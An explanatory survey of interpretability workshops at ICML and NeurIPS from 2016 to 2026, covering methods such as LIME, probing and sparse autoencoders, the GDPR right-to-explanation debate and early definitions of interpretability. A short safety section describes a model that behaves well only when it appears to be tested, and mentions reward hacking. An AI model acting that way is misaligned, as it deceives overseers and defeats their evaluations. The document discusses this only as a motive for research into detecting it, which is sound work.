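# Interpretability workshops at ICML and NeurIPS, 2016–2026: from human interpretability to mechanistic interpretability

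## Interpretability methods and how conference workshops work

Interpretability is the study of how to make a machine-learning model's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people, though researchers dispute what the word should mean. Explainable AI (XAI) is a related label for work that gives users reasons for a model's outputs, and many people use the two terms interchangeably. Since 2016 researchers in this area have met at workshops attached to two of the main machine-learning conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) meets each summer, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) meets each December. The early workshops dealt largely with predictive models that a doctor, a judge or a manager might have to rely on. By 2026 much of the attention had moved to the internal computations of large language models,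 the text-trained networks behind chatbots.

### Why people call a deep network a black box

A bank might use a points table to decide on loans. Every applicant starts at 50 points, gains 10 for each €10,000 of yearly income and loses 15 for each missed payment in the past two years. The bank lends at 60 points or more. Someone who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments gets 50 + 30 − 30 = 50, so the bank refuses. Anyone can see why, and can also see that the same person would have reached 65 and got the loan with only one missed payment.

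Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a small deep neural network that takes 40 facts about each applicant. Its first layer computes 200 weighted sums of those facts and sets the negative ones to zero. This can be written as h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of facts and W and b hold numbers that the training procedure has adjusted to fit past loans. A second layer does the same to the 200 results, and one last weighted sum gives the estimated chance of repayment. That makes 40 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 48,200 weights. The bank's staff can print them all, but it won't help much, because no single weight means "missed payments count against you". A missed payment affects the estimate through hundreds of sums, and its effect depends on everything else in the application. In this sense, the network is a black box even when the bank keeps nothing secret.

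Large models have billions of weights, and nobody chooses in advance what patterns they will learn. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, the description of a 2016 NIPS workshop, calls such learned features hard to engineer by hand and hard to interpret. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, from 2017, puts more emphasis on the practical worry. It describes doctors and judges using predictive models to help choose treatments and decide prison sentences, and says that a black box "offers little comfort to decision makers".

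### The main families of method

One response is to avoid building a black box and instead use an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for people to read directly. The points table is an example, as are short rule lists, small decision trees and generalized additive models, which compute a score as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with a separate curve for each input. An analyst can plot the curve for income and see exactly what income contributes. The drawback is that these models are restricted in form. A purely additive model, for example, cannot treat a missed payment as worse for a low earner than for a high earner unless someone adds a term for that pair of inputs.

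Post-hoc methods produce explanations for an already trained model that people cannot read. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single case. For the refused applicant, LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. The formula might show that missed payments mattered most for this applicant, but it may be wrong for the next one.

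A saliency map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For a hospital scan, a basic version calculates how much the diagnosis score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then displays the results as a heat map over the image. All such explanations face the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model computes. *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a 2017 NIPS workshop, conceded that the practical usefulness of the proposed methods still needed to be demonstrated. *Foundations of Interpretability*, a 2026 meeting at the mathematics institute IPAM, warned that even an untrained model can produce visually compelling explanations.

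In probing, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a small classifier to predict some property from them. If a linear classifier can tell from the bank network's 200 second-layer activations whether an applicant is self-employed, that information is present in the layer, even if nobody supplied it as an input. The probe alone can't show whether the network uses the information for its decision. Linear probes are popular partly because, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes, there is a large body of evidence that language models represent features as directions in activation space.

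Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a neural network through its internal weights and activations, although people also use the term more narrowly and more broadly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes the aim as reverse-engineering the network's computation into components and causal mechanisms that people can understand. Much of the work looks for circuits, which are sets of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

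To find a circuit, researchers often use activation patching. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the component probably plays little part in that behaviour. Circuits can be large, and their size depends on the model's training as well as the task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured how many components were needed to explain 90% of a model's prediction. After extra training that made the model's connections sparser, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

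Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. This can happen through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them as nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to approximate an activation vector h as a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, with more directions f than h has entries but only a few nonzero coefficients a. A common training objective is to minimise ‖h − Σaⱼfⱼ‖² + λΣ|aⱼ|, which penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features. Researchers hope that each direction will match something they can name, but the objective doesn't guarantee this because it has no term for whether a direction is meaningful to a person.

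Researchers can also intervene on a feature by steering, which means replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. If adding a supposed "politeness" direction makes the answers more polite, that is some evidence that the direction has a causal role. Steering also gives researchers a way to control the model.

These families of methods overlap. Mechanistic methods, like LIME, are usually applied after training, so they are also post-hoc in that sense. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts older explainable AI, which tended to show which parts of an input had the largest effect, with mechanistic work, which aims at a more complete causal account of what happens between input and output. Other researchers borrow concepts from cognitive science. The organisers of *CogInterp*, a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, proposed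 using the field's theories and experiments to describe how deep networks achieve complex behaviour.

### How a workshop comes about

A workshop at ICML or NeurIPS is a one-day meeting on one theme, held after the main conference. A handful of researchers propose and organise each workshop, and the conference chooses among the proposals and provides a room. The organisers arrange the speakers, write the call for papers (the public text that states the workshop's purpose and invites submissions) and choose the papers. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask for seven to nine hours of programme with enough time for discussion, and bar organisers from giving talks at their own workshop.

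Workshop slots have become hard to get. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that ICML received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. Neu and Paquette made the whole selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They first narrowed the proposals to about 70, all of which they believed would have made great workshops. They then compared those on similar topics side by side, and acknowledge that personal taste influenced their choices at that stage. NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers, assigned at least two to each proposal, and accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026).

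Organisers review workshop papers more lightly than main-conference papers, although Zamzmi and colleagues want enough reviewers for every paper to receive three reviews. They allow about a month for the process, suggesting 29 August for submissions and requiring decisions by 29 September. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so they do not count as formally published and researchers can submit them elsewhere. The 2026 mechanistic workshop at ICML has the same policy, and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) gives it as the reason for welcoming work at any stage. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), despite its title, is an index of links to papers on a preprint server.

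A NIPS symposium was larger and more general than a workshop. In 2015, as an experiment, NIPS ran up to three symposia in parallel, from 3 pm to 9 pm on the Thursday before the workshops, in spaces for around 1,200 people. Topics had to be established and of wider interest than a single workshop's. The chairs of NIPS (2017) still wanted symposia to cover a broad theme for the main conference audience, and workshops to cover a more precise topic for a medium-sized one. They particularly favored symposium themes with consequences for society. Interpretability got a symposium that year, so the chairs must have judged it to be of interest well beyond its specialists.

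Workshops are good evidence of what a group of researchers considered timely, how they justified it to colleagues, and what unfinished work others were willing to submit. They don't reliably indicate whether the results were right or how many researchers worked on a topic. For example, ICML's 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its predecessor at NeurIPS 2025 drew over 600 attendees. This is a sign of interest, but the figure comes from people proposing another edition and includes attendees who were merely curious.

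Gaps in the record and changes of title need even more careful interpretation. In its 2025 and 2026 calls for workshop proposals, ICML told prospective organisers that the first or second edition of a theme is more likely to succeed than a long-running series. The 2024 criteria contain no such preference. A series may therefore end while interest in its subject is still growing. In the same two calls, ICML also gave "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too general to make a proposal stand out, so organisers who care about safety have a reason to leave the word out of their titles.

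Counting workshops by title can easily give the wrong number, as the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) shows. In 2018, ICML listed the third WHI only under the heading *Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops*. The WHI itself appears in *Workshops*, the list from IJCAI, another AI conference that hosted the same event. In 2019, the fourth WHI merged with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)*. In 2020, ICML listed the fifth WHI under its own name again.

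### Two meanings of safety

People have justified interpretability on safety grounds throughout this period, but they have meant at least two things by safety. One is operational safety, which means reliable and checkable decisions in uses such as medicine, courts and driving. The organisers of the 2017 NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* had this in mind when they wrote that plain black-box models will not suffice for self-driving cars, because engineers need ways of understanding "their rare but costly mistakes".

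Alignment safety concerns whether advanced AI systems pursue unintended aims or deceive their overseers. If a model has learned to behave well whenever it appears to be under test, its test results will look fine however it behaves afterwards, so an overseer has a reason to examine its internal computations as well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers consider behavioural evidence insufficient for such reasons. They also give an example closer to operational safety, noting that some notions of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself.

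*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the alignment concern to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk from superintelligent machines, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned such concerns into a technical agenda. The agenda's five problems already mixed the two meanings. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers never wanted. Another was robustness when conditions differ from those in training, which matters just as much for an ordinary self-driving car in unexpected snow.

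Some safety engineers object to calling alignment "safety". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment with human values is a system requirement, which states what the system is meant to do, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may cause even while doing it. In her example, the system requirement for an automated car is that it move into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. By contrast, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety.

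Their broad definition has some appeal for deciding what to fund, but it is too coarse for reading a call for papers because it covers both a misread scan and a deceptive model. The harm that the organisers name is a better guide to which meaning applies than the method is, because the same method can fit different meanings. For example, researchers can use a probe to look for a patient's age in a diagnostic network or for signs of deception in a chatbot.

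### The workshops, 2016–2026

ICML's *All workshops at a glance* lists the table's three ICML meetings from 2016, and the conferences' own pages confirm every other entry except XAI in Action. That entry relies on an account by one of the organisers, Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. NeurIPS's *Interpretability as a Science* is scheduled for 11 December 2026 in Sydney, and that year's other NeurIPS workshops are scheduled to take place by 13 December. The table leaves out several specialised workshops from 2021 to 2025.

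| Year | Conference | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ICML | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (first WHI) |
| 2016 | ICML | Visualization for Deep Learning |
| 2016 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (on reliability and safety) |
| 2016 | NIPS | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems |
| 2017 | ICML | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (second WHI) |
| 2017 | NIPS | Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium) |
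| 2017 | NIPS | Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what? |
| 2018 | ICML | Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops (with the third WHI) |
| 2019 | ICML | Human In the Loop Learning (with the fourth WHI) |
| 2020 | ICML | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (fifth WHI) |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | XAI in Action |
| 2024 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability (first) |
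| 2025 | NeurIPS | Mechanistic Interpretability (second) |
| 2025 | NeurIPS | CogInterp: Interpreting Cognition in Deep Learning Models |
| 2026 | ICML | Mechanistic Interpretability (third) |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Interpretability as a Science |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Interpretability for Discovery |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | XAI4Science |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (third) |

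## 2016: the first Human Interpretability workshop and the separate safety workshop held the same day

The first WHI took place in New York on 23 June 2016. Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised it with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* list five invited speakers: the economist Susan Athey; the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who studies how people learn concepts; and the computer scientists Rich Caruana, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach.

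The organisers wrote in ICML's programme that the time was right because the advances in optimisation and statistical inference behind the rise of black-box models could now also help researchers fit interpretable models at large scale. Some of the papers did this, while others explained black-box models afterwards without changing them. In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton questioned whether people who used the word "interpretability" meant the same thing by it.

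### Learning rules short enough to read

Two of the organisers co-wrote *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2016), which describes classifiers built only from yes-or-no conditions, combined in two levels as either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. One of the learned rules predicts Parkinson's disease from a voice recording. It gives a positive answer if a measure called the fractal scaling exponent is above −6.7, or if four conditions hold together: the highest fundamental frequency is below 236.4 Hz, the lowest is below 181.0 Hz, a measure of shimmer (variation in loudness) is below 0.0361, and an entropy measure is below 0.480. A doctor can compare the rule with existing medical knowledge, and it does fit the low pitch and reduced changes in volume typical of patients' voices.

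Finding such rules is hard. Even the one-level version is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Su and colleagues made the search easier by scoring how wrong a rule is, not just whether it is wrong. For each mistake, they count the fewest edits to the rule that would fix it.

An invented rule for some infection might be (fever OR cough) AND (rash OR travel). An infected patient with a fever but no rash or recent travel fails the second bracket. Adding one of the patient's other symptoms to that bracket would fix the mistake, so the penalty is 1. A healthy person with a fever, a cough and a rash wrongly passes both brackets. Deleting "rash" is enough to reject this person, whereas the first bracket would need two deletions, so the penalty is again 1. The total to minimise is the sum of these penalties plus θ times the number of conditions in the rule, so a larger θ favours shorter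 rules.

One of their two algorithms starts from a rough rule and improves it one bracket at a time. While refitting a bracket, it ignores any healthy person whom another bracket already rejects. It also allows a condition to be partly present, with a value between 0 and 1, because this makes the refit a linear programme, which standard software solves well. It tries refitting each bracket, keeps the change that lowers the total most, and repeats.

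Su and colleagues compared their algorithms with older ones on ten public datasets. The largest reduction in rule length came on telescope data, where the decision-tree program C5.0 misclassified 14.1% of test cases using about 367 conditions, and their second algorithm misclassified 17.0% using about 22. Three percentage points of extra error seems acceptable for a rule that someone could read. But RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, was slightly more accurate on average, and its rules were much longer only on the two large datasets. On two other datasets, both new algorithms settled on a rule with no conditions, which is as sparse as possible but gives every case the same answer and explains nothing. Su and colleagues used the number of conditions as a proxy for interpretability, citing Feldman's research on human concept learning, and did not test whether anyone understood the results.

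### Imitating a tree ensemble

Many practitioners did not want to give up even a little accuracy. They often used tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and can predict far better than one tree. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example from household income survey data in which a single tree explained 28% of the variation in new cases and an ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%.

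Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, proposed keeping the ensemble for prediction and fitting a much simpler model to imitate it. A tree ensemble divides the space of possible inputs into regions and makes one prediction for each. Their first experiment had only two inputs, and the data followed a pattern of four squares, but the ensemble still produced 744 regions.

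Their method turns every split in the ensemble into a yes-or-no question and describes a region by its pattern of answers. It then refines four provisional regions by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It estimates how strongly each data point belongs to each region, then uses those estimates to recalculate the regions' answer patterns and average predictions. On the artificial data, the method recovered the four squares with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the ensemble.

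The results were less convincing on real data about the heating needs of buildings. Hara and Hayashi again extracted four rules, which mostly amount to predicting a higher heating load when a building's "relative compactness" is at least 0.75. They found this intuitive and inferred that the ensemble had learned something sensible. However, the four rules had an error of 20.19, compared with 0.22 for the ensemble. The ensemble must therefore be using a good deal of structure that the rules leave out, and the intuitive rules are little evidence that this other structure is sensible.

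They also reported that an ordinary decision tree did far worse, with 37 rules and an error of 168.19. This comparison is doubtful because the printed rules for that tree split relative compactness at 624.75, while the other rules split it at 0.75. Someone probably mixed up the columns.

Hara and Hayashi had to choose the number of regions by hand. In a longer paper with the same title and subtitled *A Bayesian Model Selection Approach*, they developed a way to search for the simplest model that is essentially equivalent to the ensemble (Hara and Hayashi, 2016).

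### Fitting a local surrogate, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued against restricting models for the sake of interpretability. They wrote that no short list of rules could judge the sentiment of arbitrary sentences, because the vocabulary alone is too large. They also noted that people differ in what they can use, citing one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently went through 29,050. If explanations are separate from the model, a company can adjust them to the reader, or replace the model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation.

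Their own method was LIME, which approximates a model around a single case. They had set out the procedure a few months earlier, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME looks for a simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of the case, f(z) is the black box's output for it, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original remain. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. For text, g is a weighted sum over a limited number of words.

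Suppose that a classifier gives the sentence "This is not bad" a 0.92 probability of being positive. The sentence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented. To keep the arithmetic small, LIME may delete only "not" and "bad", which leaves four versions to run through the classifier. Let D be the number of deleted words, and choose σ so that one deletion halves the weight. Two deletions then reduce it to 1/16. Weighted least squares gives

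g = −0.14 + 0.72 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.30 × (1 if "bad" is present)

| Version | Classifier's output f | Weight π | Formula's output g |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.92 | 1 | 0.88 |
| This is not | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| This is bad | 0.08 | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| This is | 0.50 | 1/16 | −0.14 |

In the explanation, both "not" and "bad" push the sentence towards "positive". For "bad", this is right near the original sentence, because deleting it from "This is not bad" lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.50, even though "This is bad" scores only 0.08. Ribeiro and colleagues got the same pattern from a real neural network and attributed it to the two words working together, which a weighted sum cannot express.

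The example also shows how much the explanation depends on σ. If all four versions had equal weight, "bad" would get a weight of exactly zero, even though the classifier hadn't changed. The formula also gives "This is" a probability of −0.14, which is impossible and shows how badly a local formula can fail a short distance away.

A longer text has too many possible versions to test, so LIME tests a sample of them. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree ensemble took under three seconds on a laptop.

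Such explanations can be useful even when they are imperfect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

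Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that explanations of different predictions may be inconsistent with one another, and that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal where the law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

### The dispute over a legal right to explanation

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to take effect in 2018 and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater. At WHI, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

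They relied on Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and lets people contest many of those it permits, and on Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could ask whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely.

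Removing race from the data would not settle that question, partly because other data, such as an address, can reveal a person's race. Goodman and Flaxman also simulated a cautious lender with data on 500 people, all of whom had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender made a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for that chance was above 90%. When fewer than 30% of the population were non-white, non-white applicants got no loans, because the lender had less data on them and so was less certain of their chance of repaying.

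Lawyers and ethicists soon objected to the legal claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, pointed out that the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Parliament had proposed a binding version and the negotiators dropped it, so the omission looks deliberate. Companies must supply the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before a decision, when they can describe only how the system works in general. Wachter and colleagues called what remained a "right to be informed".

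Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that both papers had neglected the binding text on meaningful information. They argued that information is meaningful to an ordinary person only if it lets that person do something, such as work out whether they have a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe one format, because this could rule out neural networks that companies can usefully explain in another way. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that the right would help much in either case, partly because the explanations computer scientists had developed might not be what the law requires.

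The EU's highest court ruled on the matter in 2025, after an Austrian mobile operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company that thinks the explanation would expose a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The ruling is closest to Selbst and Powles's position, and it supports Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion more than their brief argument for it.

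### The safety workshop on the same day

While WHI met in a Microsoft venue, another ICML workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, met at the Marriott hotel. Two of its six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of advanced AI. Taylor gave a talk that year on how to make future general AI systems act as intended if they resemble present-day machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents this problem as part of a research agenda on alignment.

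The workshop itself was broader than that. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016), another organiser, gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples, which are matters of operational safety. He also wrote of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", and here the alignment concern is easier to see. The call has three headings:

- Robustness covers strange or hostile inputs, including how a system can recognise them and act cautiously.
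- Adaptation is about detecting and coping with changes in the environment, even when new data have nothing in common with the training data.
- Monitoring is about how people can judge for themselves whether a large system still works well, and how they can intervene if it doesn't.

Only the last of these needs methods like WHI's. A black box with a proven limit on its errors could satisfy someone who cares about robustness. The Parkinson's rule is easy to read, but it might fail if a clinic bought a different microphone. WHI's contributors also cared about safety. Su and colleagues list it with trust and adoption as a reason for interpretability, and cite Varshney's work on engineering safety in machine learning. But they had in mind operational safety, for models that help people make decisions.

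Percy Liang helped organise the reliability workshop and was an invited speaker at WHI. His work was relevant to the reliability workshop. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017), a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, questions the usual assumption that test data resemble training data. His presence at both workshops is weak evidence of a shared programme, though, because he also helped organise a workshop on optimisation that day. Adrian Weller is a better example of a lasting link. He helped organise the reliability workshop in 2016 and joined WHI's three founders in editing its next proceedings, *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017).

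A third workshop on 23 June, Visualization for Deep Learning, was about the networks themselves. Its organisers wanted tools for looking inside a network during training and use, so that researchers could check for expected behaviour, notice unexpected behaviour and design better networks. They did not give safety as a reason for this work in ICML's programme.

In December, Kim, Andrew Wilson and William Herlands organised Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems at NIPS in Barcelona (NIPS, 2016). They were interested in models that give new insight into the data as well as accurate predictions, and their topics ranged from additive models and rules to deep learning and causality (NIPS, 2016). This makes interpretability useful for science as well as for checking decisions.

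The reliability workshop had a second edition at the same conference. No MIRI staff were among the organisers, but its question was closer to alignment. In his April call for the first edition, Steinhardt had asked how people could monitor large systems. In the NIPS call, Steinhardt (2016) asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored the workshop and counted 29 papers "in AI safety" there. Both workshops took place on 9 December, so for the second time that year anyone interested in interpretability and safety had to choose between them or divide the day.

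## The dispute over what interpretability means, 2016–2019

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in and around the workshops disagreed about what it means to ask for an interpretable model. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients are likely to return within 30 days of going home, so that it can send nurses to visit them. It could train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability, or a deep neural network. The researchers disagreed about what its doctors would mean if they asked for whichever is more interpretable.

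In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained models to predict hospital readmission, using data on hundreds of thousands of patients with thousands of attributes each. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random readmitted patient a higher score than a random patient who wasn't readmitted. Logistic regression reached 0.752, and LogitBoost, a black-box method, reached 0.784. A generalized additive model with some pairwise terms, which they described as intelligible, reached 0.783. Caruana presented the study at NIPS in 2016, in a talk called *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*.

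### Lipton's taxonomy

In his paper for the first WHI, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined, rather than having a definition that everyone agreed on but nobody had written down.

The usual test scores require only a model's predictions and the right answers. If people also demand an interpretation, Lipton reasoned, they must care about something that these scores leave out. He found five such aims, which would mean different things to the hospital:

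- **Trust** may just mean confidence that the model is accurate, and then a good test score is enough. It may also mean being comfortable with handing over the decision. That depends on which patients the model gets wrong, because doctors should stay involved if they would have judged those patients correctly.
- **Causality** matters if doctors hope to learn why patients come back. The model has learned only associations, but these may suggest experiments.
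- **Transferability** means that the model keeps working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them. In the 1990s, as Caruana and colleagues recount, models learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and a hospital that used the models to send low-risk patients home would have put them in danger.
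- **Informativeness** matters when a doctor makes the final decision and wants more than a score, such as a few similar past cases.
- **Fairness** requires some way to check for discrimination and to contest a decision.

An explanation of a model's prediction can serve one aim and be useless for another. For example, three similar past cases might help a doctor think about an unusual patient, but they won't show whether the model discriminates.

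Lipton then distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm.

Lipton called a model simulatable, and in that sense transparent, if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. At five seconds per multiplication, a logistic regression with 4,000 features would take a person about five and a half hours per patient. A neural network with ten inputs and five hidden units has 55 weights, excluding constants, and would take under five minutes. But a decision tree with 1,000 end points may need only about ten questions for any one patient, so a nurse could follow each prediction without grasping the whole tree.

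Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The regression seems to do well here, since each weight belongs to a named feature. But Lipton warned that weights can change with the choice of features, and that the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign. The same could happen with home visits. Suppose there are 100 frail patients and 100 sturdier ones. Of the frail patients, 80 get a visit and 24 of them come back (30%), while 8 of the 20 without a visit come back (40%). Of the sturdier patients, 20 get a visit and 1 comes back (5%), while 8 of the 80 without a visit come back (10%). Visits go with lower return rates in both groups. But if the hospital has no record of frailty, the data show a 25% return rate with visits and 16% without, so the model gives visits a weight that makes them look harmful.

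The regression has a clear advantage at the level of the algorithm, because mathematicians can prove that its training will settle on a unique solution and have no such guarantee for deep networks. This is the only one of the three senses in which Lipton accepted without qualification that linear models are more interpretable. But a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and these may mean little to a doctor, while a network can work from nearly raw records, whose entries a doctor can understand.

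Post-hoc explanations can take the form of text, pictures, local approximations such as LIME, or examples similar to the case at hand. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this sense, since nobody can inspect how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. He warned that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" that disguised racial or gender discrimination, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce equally plausible and misleading ones. He was also wary of giving up accuracy just to win doctors over, and returned to the subject in "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!", a paper for the 2017 NIPS symposium.

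### Doshi-Velez and Kim on when to explain and how to test it

Lipton wanted researchers to say which meaning they had in mind. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also wanted evidence. They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". That definition wouldn't help the hospital choose a model, but the paper is more useful on when people need explanations and how to evaluate them.

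They argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formulated a problem, which is different from uncertainty. If the hospital has treated few patients over 95, its predictions for them will be unreliable, but a statistician can estimate how unreliable. When the formulation is missing something, nobody can quantify the effect. For example, the hospital wants patients to recover, but its model predicts readmission. A patient who dies at home after two weeks is never readmitted, so the case is labeled a good outcome in the training data. The model could get an excellent test score while rating dying patients as low-risk. An explanation might expose the problem by showing that signs of terminal illness lower the predicted risk.

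Doshi-Velez and Kim saw no need for explanations where mistakes have minor consequences, or where people have studied and tested a system enough to trust it. They counted aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need none, so in their view high stakes alone do not create the need. They still listed safety as a reason for explanations, because nobody can write down every situation in which a complex system might fail. Their example was the operational safety of a semi-autonomous car. They also listed mismatched objectives, where a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. This is closer to alignment safety, though their example was a clinical system that controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

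Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded test, which uses real users and the real task, gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive. The hospital could give some discharge nurses only the scores and others the scores with explanations, then compare how many of the model's mistakes each group catches. They thought it important to compare the results with how well people do when another person writes the explanations.

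A human-grounded test uses a simpler task, often with lay people. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures what they prefer. In forward simulation, they see a patient's record and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. The two simulation tasks measure whether people can anticipate the model, even if the model is wrong about the patient.

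In a functionally grounded test, researchers measure a proxy without involving people, such as the number of rules. This makes sense once earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding. By this standard, the condition counts that Su and colleagues reported in 2016 can show that a rule is short, but not that doctors understand it.

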